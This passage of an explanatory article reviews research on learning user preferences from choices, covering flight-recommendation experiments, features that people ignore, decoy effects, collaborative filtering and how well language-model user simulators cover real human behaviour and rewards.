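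Gemma must therefore have scored below 37% with the users the researchers left out. If each stated reward function counts once in the 60%, and the participants stated more than about 86 different ones, Gemma did worse than random guessing with the omitted users. That is plausible if the model assumes common tastes, because it would keep recommending cheap flights to people who want expensive ones.

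Gemma's answers about what users prefer only partly support this explanation. When asked before a user had made any picks, it gave a high probability to "no preference" for most features and predicted a moderate preference only for fewer stops. Gemini 1.5 Pro's expectations were closer to those of a typical traveller. Qiu and colleagues caution that Gemma's answers may not reflect the assumptions behind its recommendations.

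One interpretation of the increase from 37% to 60% is that a uniform sample understates how well an assistant would serve typical travellers, most of whom want cheap flights.

A uniform sample also exposes failures on unusual users that an average over real people would hide. Suppose that 90% of travellers have common tastes. One assistant matches 62% of their picks but only 30% of everyone else's. Another matches 59% for both groups. Averaged over all travellers, the assistants score 58.8% and 59%, although the second is about twice as accurate for people with unusual tastes.

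Another test by Qiu and colleagues supports the second reading. They gave the assistants 100 new option sets and determined the right answers from the participants' ratings instead of their actual choices. Untrained Gemma was the most accurate at the start but became less accurate as it saw more picks. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses ended up the most accurate. Untrained Gemma's good score with real people therefore came from its initial guesses, and it would be of little use to a traveller whose preferences did not match them.

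Both readings can be right, because a uniform sample tests whether an assistant can learn, while a realistic sample estimates how well it will do on average. But a uniform sample is a crude way to find unusual users. Perhaps nobody wants a long, expensive flight with two stops, so failing to serve such a user may harm no one. An experimenter could instead simulate the rarer reward functions that participants stated and report those results separately. The ratings could also show how many travellers care about only one or two features. A uniform sample contains very few such users when flights have many features.

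### People as assistants

In their other human study, Qiu and colleagues asked 720 people to play the assistant to 48 of the simulated users, 15 per user. In each round, a participant recommended one of three flights, learned which one the user preferred, and then rated what they thought the user's preferences were. They could look back at earlier rounds. The researchers added an easy round at the end, with flights that differed in only one feature, and excluded anyone who failed it.

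The participants' accuracy rose from 39% in the first round to 47% in the fifth. They did better than the small untrained models, slightly worse than the larger ones, and far worse than the Bayesian Assistant, which reached 81%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the participants because they had seen only four picks when they made the fifth recommendation, whereas the final scores of the models and the Bayesian Assistant were based on five.

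The participants' ratings of the user's preferences became steadily more accurate. When a program recommended flights according to their final ratings, it was right 45% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves, whereas using a program this way raised untrained Gemma's accuracy by 11 points. The participants' own recommendations matched the program's only 42% of the time, so they don't seem to have based their recommendations on the preferences they reported.

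Qiu and colleagues suggest that people fall back on simple rules when they have little evidence, such as always recommending the cheapest flight. Their example is a user who strongly prefers early departures, weakly prefers short flights and does not care about price:

| User's pick | Cheapest flight | Participants who recommended the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| $190 | $190 | 67% |
| $100 | $100 | 33% |
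| $370 | $280 | 60% |

This user happened to take the cheapest flight in the first two option sets, and no other single feature explains both picks, so recommending the cheapest flight in the third set was a sensible but wrong guess. In the second set, only a third of the participants recommended the cheapest flight. The example shows how a simple rule can mislead people, but it is weak evidence that they generally rely on one.

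The participants may also have expected the users to have the preferences of ordinary travellers. Qiu and colleagues drew the 48 users from a population in which as many people prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. The 47% is therefore a poor measure of how well people could predict the choices of a friend or a regular customer.

### Learning from words as well as picks

An assistant could learn more per round if users also described what they wanted. Lin and colleagues measured how much this helps in FLIGHTPREF, the game in which a customer describes the best of three flights to an assistant. Pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played 813 games and produced 2,568 descriptions. The researchers kept the 91 highest-scoring games for testing.

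Their model assumes that customers choose their words for two reasons: to get the right flight booked now, and to explain their tastes for later. It combines these in one likelihood:

P(words | w, O) = α · P_flight(words | w, O) + (1 − α) · P_taste(words | w)

The first term is high for words that single out the best flight in the option set O under the weights w. The second is high for words that describe those weights, regardless of which flights are on offer. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5 and used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the weights. With α at 1, the model learns only from the flight the words single out, and with α at 0 it learns only from the description of the weights.

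They tested each version on 1,000 random sets of three flights and averaged the results over all rounds. For comparison, they calculated how well an assistant would do if it knew some of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others:

| What the assistant learns from or knows | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The flight that the words point to | 52.8% |
| The description of tastes | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
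| Two of the eight weights | 51.5% |
| Three of the eight weights | 60.2% |

Descriptions helped most in the early rounds, because customers tended to mention the features they felt most strongly about. In later rounds they often repeated those features, while the flights they wanted still gave new information about the rest. Some descriptions, such as "the cheaper the better", added little information beyond the choice itself. A customer who said they would never fly with Delta or American if they had a choice revealed much more.

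The 52.8% understates what an assistant could learn from picks. The model never saw which flight the customer selected, so one of its components had to infer this from the customer's words, and it was right 74% of the time. When Lin and colleagues skipped the rounds in which it was wrong, the combined model's lead over the description-only model after six descriptions grew from two points to six. A booking site records the actual selection, so an assistant there would not have to infer it.

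The results may not carry over fully to people who describe their own tastes. Lin and colleagues gave the customers random preferences and showed them the weights. The test games were also the ones where the pairs communicated best. A real traveller may not know how much a stopover bothers them, or may not think to mention it. Lin and colleagues suggest studying real preferences with a prior that reflects common tastes, such as a liking for cheap flights.

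### Features that people ignore

Economists have long estimated what people value with choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options. Many people ignore some features of the options, but the usual analysis assumes dense weights, meaning that everyone takes every feature into account.

Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, summarise a review by Petrolia and Hwang of 32 articles on people ignoring features of the options they choose between. On average, 47% of people considered every feature, 42% ignored at least one feature other than cost, and 30% ignored cost, though that last figure ranged from 0% to 78%. Hindsley and colleagues also found that about three quarters of the 70 articles with choice experiments in six leading journals from 2021 to 2025 did not mention this issue.

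The flight task allows for ignored features, because each weight can be zero. With four features, 41% of the simulated users care about all of them and 20% do not care about price. These shares are not far from the averages in the review. With eight features, the average simulated user still cares about more than six. The match is less reassuring in that case, because the review's averages do not show how many features each person ignored.

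The flight task also leaves out users who ignore every feature, though such people may be common in surveys. Hindsley and colleagues reanalysed two surveys with a model that divides people into a group that shares one set of weights and a group that gives every feature zero weight and so picks at random. The second group made up 24% of people in a survey about restoring Sarasota Bay in Florida and 45% in one about charter fishing trips. Their random picks had pulled the estimates towards zero, and once the model allowed for this group, the estimated weight on cost was 50% larger in the first survey and 57% larger in the second.

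Such estimates may be too high. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* that the usual models often confuse ignoring a feature with caring about it only a little. Stops would rarely decide the choice of a traveller who gives them a weight of −0.1, so that traveller could easily seem to ignore them.

Repeating the same answer is a more direct sign of inattention, though an imperfect one. *Does fare communication format matter?* (2026) found that 11.3% of respondents in a public-transport experiment selected the same option in all eight choices. Excluding these respondents barely changed the main results.

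For an assistant, why people ignore a feature matters as much as how many do. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* distinguishes people who do not care about a feature from those who ignore it to simplify a complicated choice. A weight of zero is correct for the first group, but the second group's weight depends on how much information is on the screen. A traveller who skips the baggage rules when comparing ten flights may care about them a great deal at the airport, so an assistant that infers a weight of zero could predict the traveller's clicks and still book the wrong flight.

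### Choices that shift when an option is added

Another line of research challenges the assumption of a fixed reward function. If a user's rewards are fixed, adding a flight to the list should never make one of the other flights more popular. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* gives the formal version of this principle, called regularity:

P(i | larger set) ≤ P(i | smaller set)

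Here i is any option in the smaller set. A softmax chooser always satisfies this condition, because a new option adds a term to the denominator and so lowers the probability of every other option. A strict maximiser satisfies it too.

*Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which people's choices did not fit the softmax formula. One group chose between $6 and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. Another group could also choose a plain, less attractive pen. Only 2% took the plain pen, but the share who took the nice one rose to 46%. Under the softmax formula, the ratio of people taking the nice pen to people taking the money would have stayed the same, and about 35% would have taken the nice pen.

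Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and the inferior option a decoy. The effect could mislead an assistant that learns from choices among flights. Suppose a site lists a cheap, slow flight, a fast, expensive one, and a third that is slightly slower and more expensive than the fast one. If the user picks the fast flight because the third one makes it more attractive, the assistant will attribute the choice to a concern for speed and expect the user to pick the fast flight even when the third is gone.

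Researchers disagree about when the attraction effect occurs. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, review studies that found it only when the options were described in numbers. For example, a picture of a mouldy apple did not make people more likely to choose a good apple over an orange. In their own experiment, they found a robust effect, whose strength depended on the order of the options and on whether the options were described with numbers or graphs.

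*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that adding an option reliably changed how often people chose one existing option relative to another. But the attraction effect only weakly increased an option's share of all choices. The evidence against the softmax formula, which requires that ratio to stay constant, is therefore stronger than the evidence against regularity.

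The flight task meets some of the conditions for the decoy effect because it describes three options in numbers. For a traveller who prefers low values of all four features, about 41% of random option sets contain a flight that exactly one of the other two matches or beats on every feature. Such flights may act as decoys and cause some of the participants' inconsistent choices. However, decoys in laboratory experiments closely resemble the option they are meant to help, and random flights often do not.

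In ordinary shopping the effect seems to be small. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain, using pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other better rated. When one wine of a pair was cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale, customers' preference for it rose by roughly 1%. The effect was much weaker among frequent wine buyers, who may rely more on experience.

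Devine and colleagues had to infer which wines were available from what other customers bought at the same shop on the same day, so they may have missed some decoys. Still, a shift of this size would rarely change what an assistant infers about a regular customer. The 40% of choices that contradicted people's ratings are a much larger problem.

### Hypothetical flights and online participants

*Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 effects of this kind. The attraction effect was among the best supported, but Lang found that the experiments were generally unrealistic, mainly because people's choices had no economic consequences. The human flight studies have the same weakness. Nobody paid for a flight or took one, so a participant could give up a $500 saving without losing any money. Hindsley and colleagues describe earlier research on fishing trips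 in which the values inferred from hypothetical choices differed widely from those inferred from real trips. The gap narrowed when the analysis accounted for features that people ignored.

The flights were also unrealistic. One option set included a 30-minute flight with one stop and a 12-hour flight with two stops. No real route offers that choice, so participants could not draw on their experience of a particular journey.

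Showing only four features may also have drawn people's attention to them. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) argues that if an experiment describes political candidates only by age and gender, respondents will probably focus on those two attributes. A traveller on a real site might choose by airline or airport and hardly notice the departure time.

The 500 participants who played users all reported English as their primary language, and 40% were from the United States. Their median completion time was just over five minutes, including two and a half minutes of compulsory thinking time. They were not necessarily careless. *Mode and Frame Matter* compared ways of running choice experiments and found that members of internet panels were more likely to say they had considered every feature than people who answered by mail or in an interview. The panel members may have paid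 more attention, or they may have described themselves more favorably.

These limits make the 60% hard to interpret. It might be higher with a better scale and more realistic flights, and lower for travellers who have not just rated their preferences and been told to follow them. The finding that tastes cluster is more secure, because a general preference for cheap flights does not depend on the details of the experiment. But the ratings are a poor guide to how common each reward function is, because with 500 people and 624 possible reward functions, the estimated share of most of them depends on a few answers or none.

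## Records of real users and how simulated ones compare

Online shops and review sites have records of far more people than the 500 who played users in the flight study, and the people in these records were spending their own money and time. The records can help determine how many dimensions real preferences have and whether language-model simulators vary as much as real users do.

### Features that nobody listed

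In the flight task, the experimenters chose the four features. Records of wine purchases or film ratings don't come with a list of features, and the options differ in many ways. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that this makes it unclear which difference led to a choice. Their method uses a set of choices to propose the dimensions that people may have cared about.

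Collaborative filtering avoids the problem by predicting a person's choices from those of people with similar histories. A common version gives each user u a short list of weights and each item i a short list of feature values, and infers both from the data:

score(u, i) = a₁(u)·b₁(i) + a₂(u)·b₂(i) + … + aₖ(u)·bₖ(i)

This is the same weighted sum as before, except that nobody chose the features. The effective dimension of users' preferences is the smallest k that accounts for most of the differences between users.

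*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) models wine purchases. In the model, a customer's reward for a wine depends on its listed region, grape and price tier, and on hidden features inferred from which wines the same people buy. The hidden features might reflect prestige, or a flavour that several grapes share.

Choices alone cannot settle what the hidden features mean. With two of them, for example:

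a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) + ½(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)

The sum and difference of the two features therefore work exactly as well as the originals, so records can show how many dimensions a population's tastes have without identifying them.

*GenZ* (2025) looks for features of films, describable in words, that predict the values collaborative filtering assigns to each film in Netflix data. One feature it found concerned the composer John Williams and cut across genres. Others concerned prestige or particular periods. For films outside the training data, a weighted sum of the features gave predictions whose cosine similarity to the actual values was about 0.59, or an angle of 54 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation. A neural network did worse, at 0.52, which is mildly encouraging for modelling tastes as weighted sums. But the named features missed much of what distinguished the films,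 and *GenZ* cautions that other films or other viewers would probably produce different features.

*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compares three ways to represent a user: a record of the items they interacted with, a written profile of their preferences, and a table of features that a language model extracts from the profile. The written profiles predicted preferences much better than collaborative filtering for users with little history, and remained competitive as histories grew. A compact table kept most of the text's predictive value, which suggests that a list of named features can capture much of what people want. However, a table that is compact compared with free text can still have far more columns than the flight task has features. Combining all three representations worked best, so each must have missed something that the others captured.

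*Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025) found that a user's reviews of items helped language models predict ratings more than a general description of the user's preferences did. In FLIGHTPREF, descriptions of tastes were more useful than the flight that the customer's words indicated, but those customers could see their weights. People who have to describe their tastes from memory may reveal more when they talk about something they have read or watched.

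Preferences can also be easier to learn when the options vary in only a few ways. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck et al., 2026) used rental listings from two European cities and found that learning preferences over a compressed set of features improved the accuracy of pairwise rankings by 12%. As with stops and flight duration, an assistant loses little by merging size and rent where larger flats nearly always cost more, but it could go wrong in a city where they do not.

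### What a low dimension would save

Suppose that flights have eight features, but travellers' weights differ along only three combinations of them, such as a general dislike of expense, of long journeys and of inflexible tickets. With five levels for each combination, the problem becomes much smaller:

| | Eight separate weights | Three shared dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reward functions | 390,624 | 124 |
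| Distinct preferences of strict maximisers | 384,064 | 98 |
| Fewest rounds that could identify a user, with three options each | 12 | 5 |
| Average number of users within 30 degrees, in a random sample of 1,000 | 1.3 | 67 |

At 100 recommendations per second, testing a language model on all 124 users would take about half an hour, compared with 68 days for all 390,624. Coverage, measured by distance to the nearest sampled user, would also stop being a problem, because almost everyone would have dozens of close neighbours in the sample.

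The assistant gets these savings only if it knows the three combinations, which it would have to learn from other people's choices. It would then serve new users better the more they resemble those people.

### What a low dimension would hide

A few dimensions can account for nearly all the variation in a population and still leave out one that matters to a small group. Suppose three weights vary across travellers as they do on the five-level scale, with a variance of 0.5 each. Suppose also that 1% of travellers have a weight of 1 or −1 on the cancellation policy, in equal numbers, and the rest have a weight of zero. Cancellation then contributes 0.01 to a total variance of 1.51. A model with only the other three dimensions captures 99.3% of the variation, and most researchers would not add a fourth.

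A traveller might care equally about a low price and a generous cancellation policy, and about nothing else. The three-dimensional model can represent only the concern for price, which is 45 degrees from the traveller's true weights. If feature differences are equally likely to point in any direction, the model will mispredict a quarter of this traveller's choices between two flights. Even if it mispredicted that many for the whole 1%, its average accuracy would fall by only 0.25 percentage points.

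The omission also affects tests. If an experimenter draws simulated users from the three-dimensional model, none of them will care about cancellation, however large the sample. To include users who do, the experimenter would have to add a separate group whose weights lie outside the model.

### One model in place of many people

Language-model simulators might supply some of the missing variety, because they can play any user an experimenter can describe. They also predict people's choices well. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

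However, success at predicting individuals is poor evidence that a simulated population is diverse, because a simulator can achieve it by giving the same answer every time. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two lives. Two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time, but a thousand copies of it would include nobody who prefers the second life.

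Some simulated populations are too uniform. The marketing news site PPC Land describes tests in which language models rated product ideas as if they were shoppers. The models mostly gave neutral ratings and rarely used the ends of the scale. The average similarity between the distributions of their ratings and real consumers' ratings was 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models answered in words and a program converted the words to ratings, the scores rose to 0.88 and 0.80, so part of the apparent uniformity came from how the researchers asked for ratings.

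Even a perfect match of this kind would not show what each person wants. VentureBeat notes that the method reproduces a population's behaviour and is not claimed to predict individual consumers. For flights, a simulated population could have the right share of people who want low prices and the right share who want short flights, but the wrong share who want both.

### Coverage of human conversations

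*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) measures how fully language-model simulators reproduce the range of human behaviour in conversation. The conversations cover customer service for a shop and an airline, programming help, and general chat. The paper calculates 19 numbers from the user's side of each conversation, such as average message length, the rate of polite phrases and how often the user pushes back. After rescaling the numbers so that none dominates, it treats each conversation as a point in 19-dimensional space.

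Its coverage measure is based on distance to the nearest neighbour, in both directions:

coverage = 1 − (D₁ + D₂) / 2d, or 0 if that is negative

D₁ is the average distance from a human conversation to the nearest simulated one, and it is high when the simulator misses some kinds of people. D₂ is the average distance from a simulated conversation to the nearest human one, and it is high when the simulator behaves unlike any real user. Both are compared with d, the average distance between two human conversations.

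The study compares four kinds of simulator. The default one follows only the task's standard instructions. The second adds ten personas that a language model writes in one go. The third also has ten personas per task, but they come from a program that a language model edited repeatedly, keeping the versions whose users were most humanlike and most varied. The fourth uses the same program before any editing, and its coverage was lower than the edited version's in every setting. The average scores for the other three were:

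| Conversations | People (group size) | Default simulator | Ten prompted personas | Ten evolved personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 0.61 (3) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Shop and airline | 0.62 (3) | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Programming | 0.69 (10) | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| General chat | 0.70 (10) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Some rows use different language models, so the rows are not directly comparable. Within a row, asking for ten personas does not guarantee variety, and in programming it lowered the score.

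People do not score 1 because each score compares a small group with everyone. In customer service, three people attempted each task, too few to include someone close to every kind of customer. If their conversations are part of the human data, D₂ is zero, and a score of 0.61 means that D₁ is 0.78 times d. On average, a customer is then only slightly closer to the nearest of the three than to a random person. Only the complete set of human conversations, compared with itself, is certain to score 1.

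Group size also makes some of the comparisons unfair. Adding users to a group can only reduce D₁, and the evolved personas come in groups of ten, while the customer-service groups contain three people. The evolved personas' score of 0.60 for the shop therefore doesn't show that they are as varied as people. The default simulator is at a disadvantage because it has only one conversation per customer-service task. In the last two rows, which compare ten personas with ten people, the evolved personas fall short by 0.08 and 0.17.

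A simulator can get a substantial part of the score without any variety, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of people have a simulated counterpart. Ten identical simulated users who all behave exactly like the average person would score at least 0.29 if human conversations follow a normal distribution. In that case, the average distance from a human conversation to the centre is d/√2, or 0.71d, so D₁ is 0.71d and D₂ is no larger.

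By the same reasoning, scores near zero show that the default simulators are unlike people as well as too similar to each other. In customer service, the default simulator wrote 55 words per message, compared with 9 for people and 11 for the evolved personas. Averaged across features, the evolved personas' distributions overlapped with the human ones by 79%, and the default simulator's by 56%.

Training on more realistic simulated users may also produce better assistants. The researchers trained one agent on conversations with the default simulator and another on a mixture that included the evolved personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the other. This is weak evidence by itself, because the difference has a standard error of roughly 6 points with about 120 chats per agent. The agent trained on the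 mixture also took fewer unwanted actions (10.2% compared with 18.6%).

### Better coverage, different results

A simulator can resemble people more closely and still give a worse estimate of how well an assistant serves them. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested this in *CUEing User Simulators* with 483 conversations between people and a customer-service agent. Their method, CUE, learns from about 170,000 conversations to represent a user's style and behaviour as a list of numbers. It can then sample new lists and turn each into written instructions for a language model.

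They used the same kind of coverage measure and also compared the agent's success rate with simulated users to its success rate with people, which was 61%:

| Language model that plays the user | Coverage, default simulator | Coverage, CUE | Error in success rate, default simulator | Error in success rate, CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.63 | 21 points | 32 points |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.64 | 0.83 | 9 points | 10 points |
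| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.83 | 21 points | 12 points |

CUE improved coverage with all three models but improved the estimate of the success rate with only one. With Llama, coverage rose from nearly zero to 0.63 while the estimate got worse. Kantharuban and Mueller suggest that adding a persona can make a simulator more humanlike but also change how difficult the task is or how much the user cooperates. They recommend checking outcomes directly.

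Another of their tests separates the two directions that the coverage score adds together. It uses 5,284 conversations from PRISM, a study of how a diverse group of people talk to chatbots, and counts two conversations as neighbours if their writing styles are within a distance of 0.05. CUE's simulated users were the most realistic by this measure. About 81% of their conversations had a human neighbour, compared with 67% for the next best simulator. But CUE missed more of the human conversations than two other simulators did. Only 69% of the human conversations had a neighbour from CUE, compared with 80% for USP and 78% for UserLM.

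Not all of the remaining 31% are failures of CUE, because some people write unlike anyone else in the study. Most human conversations had another human conversation within a distance of 0.10, but fewer would have one within 0.05. An experimenter worried about neglected users should still look at the second percentage, because a combined score can hide it. The behavioural measure does not reveal the difference on PRISM, where every reported simulator scored at least 0.86.

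"Coverage" can also mean how many of the assistant's failures a test finds, instead of how many kinds of users it includes. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) counts the tasks in which a test finds at least one failure. Its method returns to a point partway through a conversation, generates three alternative user replies, and continues with the one least similar to the original. With six conversations per airline task, the tests found failures in 43 tasks when four of the six were such continuations, compared with 40 when all six started from the beginning. The method is an efficient way to find failures, but the count can rise without the simulated users becoming more like real ones.

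### Similar conversations, different rewards

None of these scores measures coverage of reward functions. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, all ten personas for a task pursue the same goal and differ only in how they communicate. Kantharuban and Mueller deliberately exclude products and other task content from the instructions they use to train CUE. In the flight task, the equivalent would be ten travellers who all have the weights (−1, −0.5) on price and duration, though one is curt, one is suspicious, and one forgets to mention the dates. Such a sample might cover human conversation quite well while including only one of the 624 reward functions.

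Conversely, two travellers may write identical polite messages and want opposite flights. To measure coverage of reward functions, an experimenter would have to show the same varied option sets to people and to simulated users, estimate everyone's weights from their choices, and find the distance from each person's weights to those of the nearest simulated user.

### What records leave out

Records of real choices could provide the human side of that comparison, but people choose only from what they see. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* treats a customer as preferring one type of wine to another if they bought the first and never the second. Suppose 30% of customers would buy wine A if they saw it, 30% would buy wine B if they saw it, and the two choices are independent. Every customer sees A, but only 20% see B. About 28% of customers then buy only A and 4% buy only B. Among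 those who bought exactly one of the two, this rule would count 87% as preferring A, although the wines are equally popular.

An assistant that recommended wines based on this evidence would show A even more often, which would skew the next year's records further towards it. Recording which wines each customer saw would correct the error, as would occasionally showing some wines at random, but more data of the same kind would not.

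People may also want things that their past behaviour does not reflect. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) gives the example of a user who would like long, thoughtful videos about history but has rarely watched any. A simulator fitted to this user's viewing record would rarely choose them either, so an assistant that did well with the simulator could still disappoint the user.

Rare users are the hardest to study in this way. If 100,000 people make a million choices, a group that makes up 0.01% of the population is ten people, who contribute about 100 choices. If the site stocks little that suits them, they may leave sooner and contribute even less, while regular customers keep returning. Kantharuban and Mueller note that each conversation, rather than each person, counts once in their training data, so a simulator fitted to such records will mostly learn to imitate the people who return most often.
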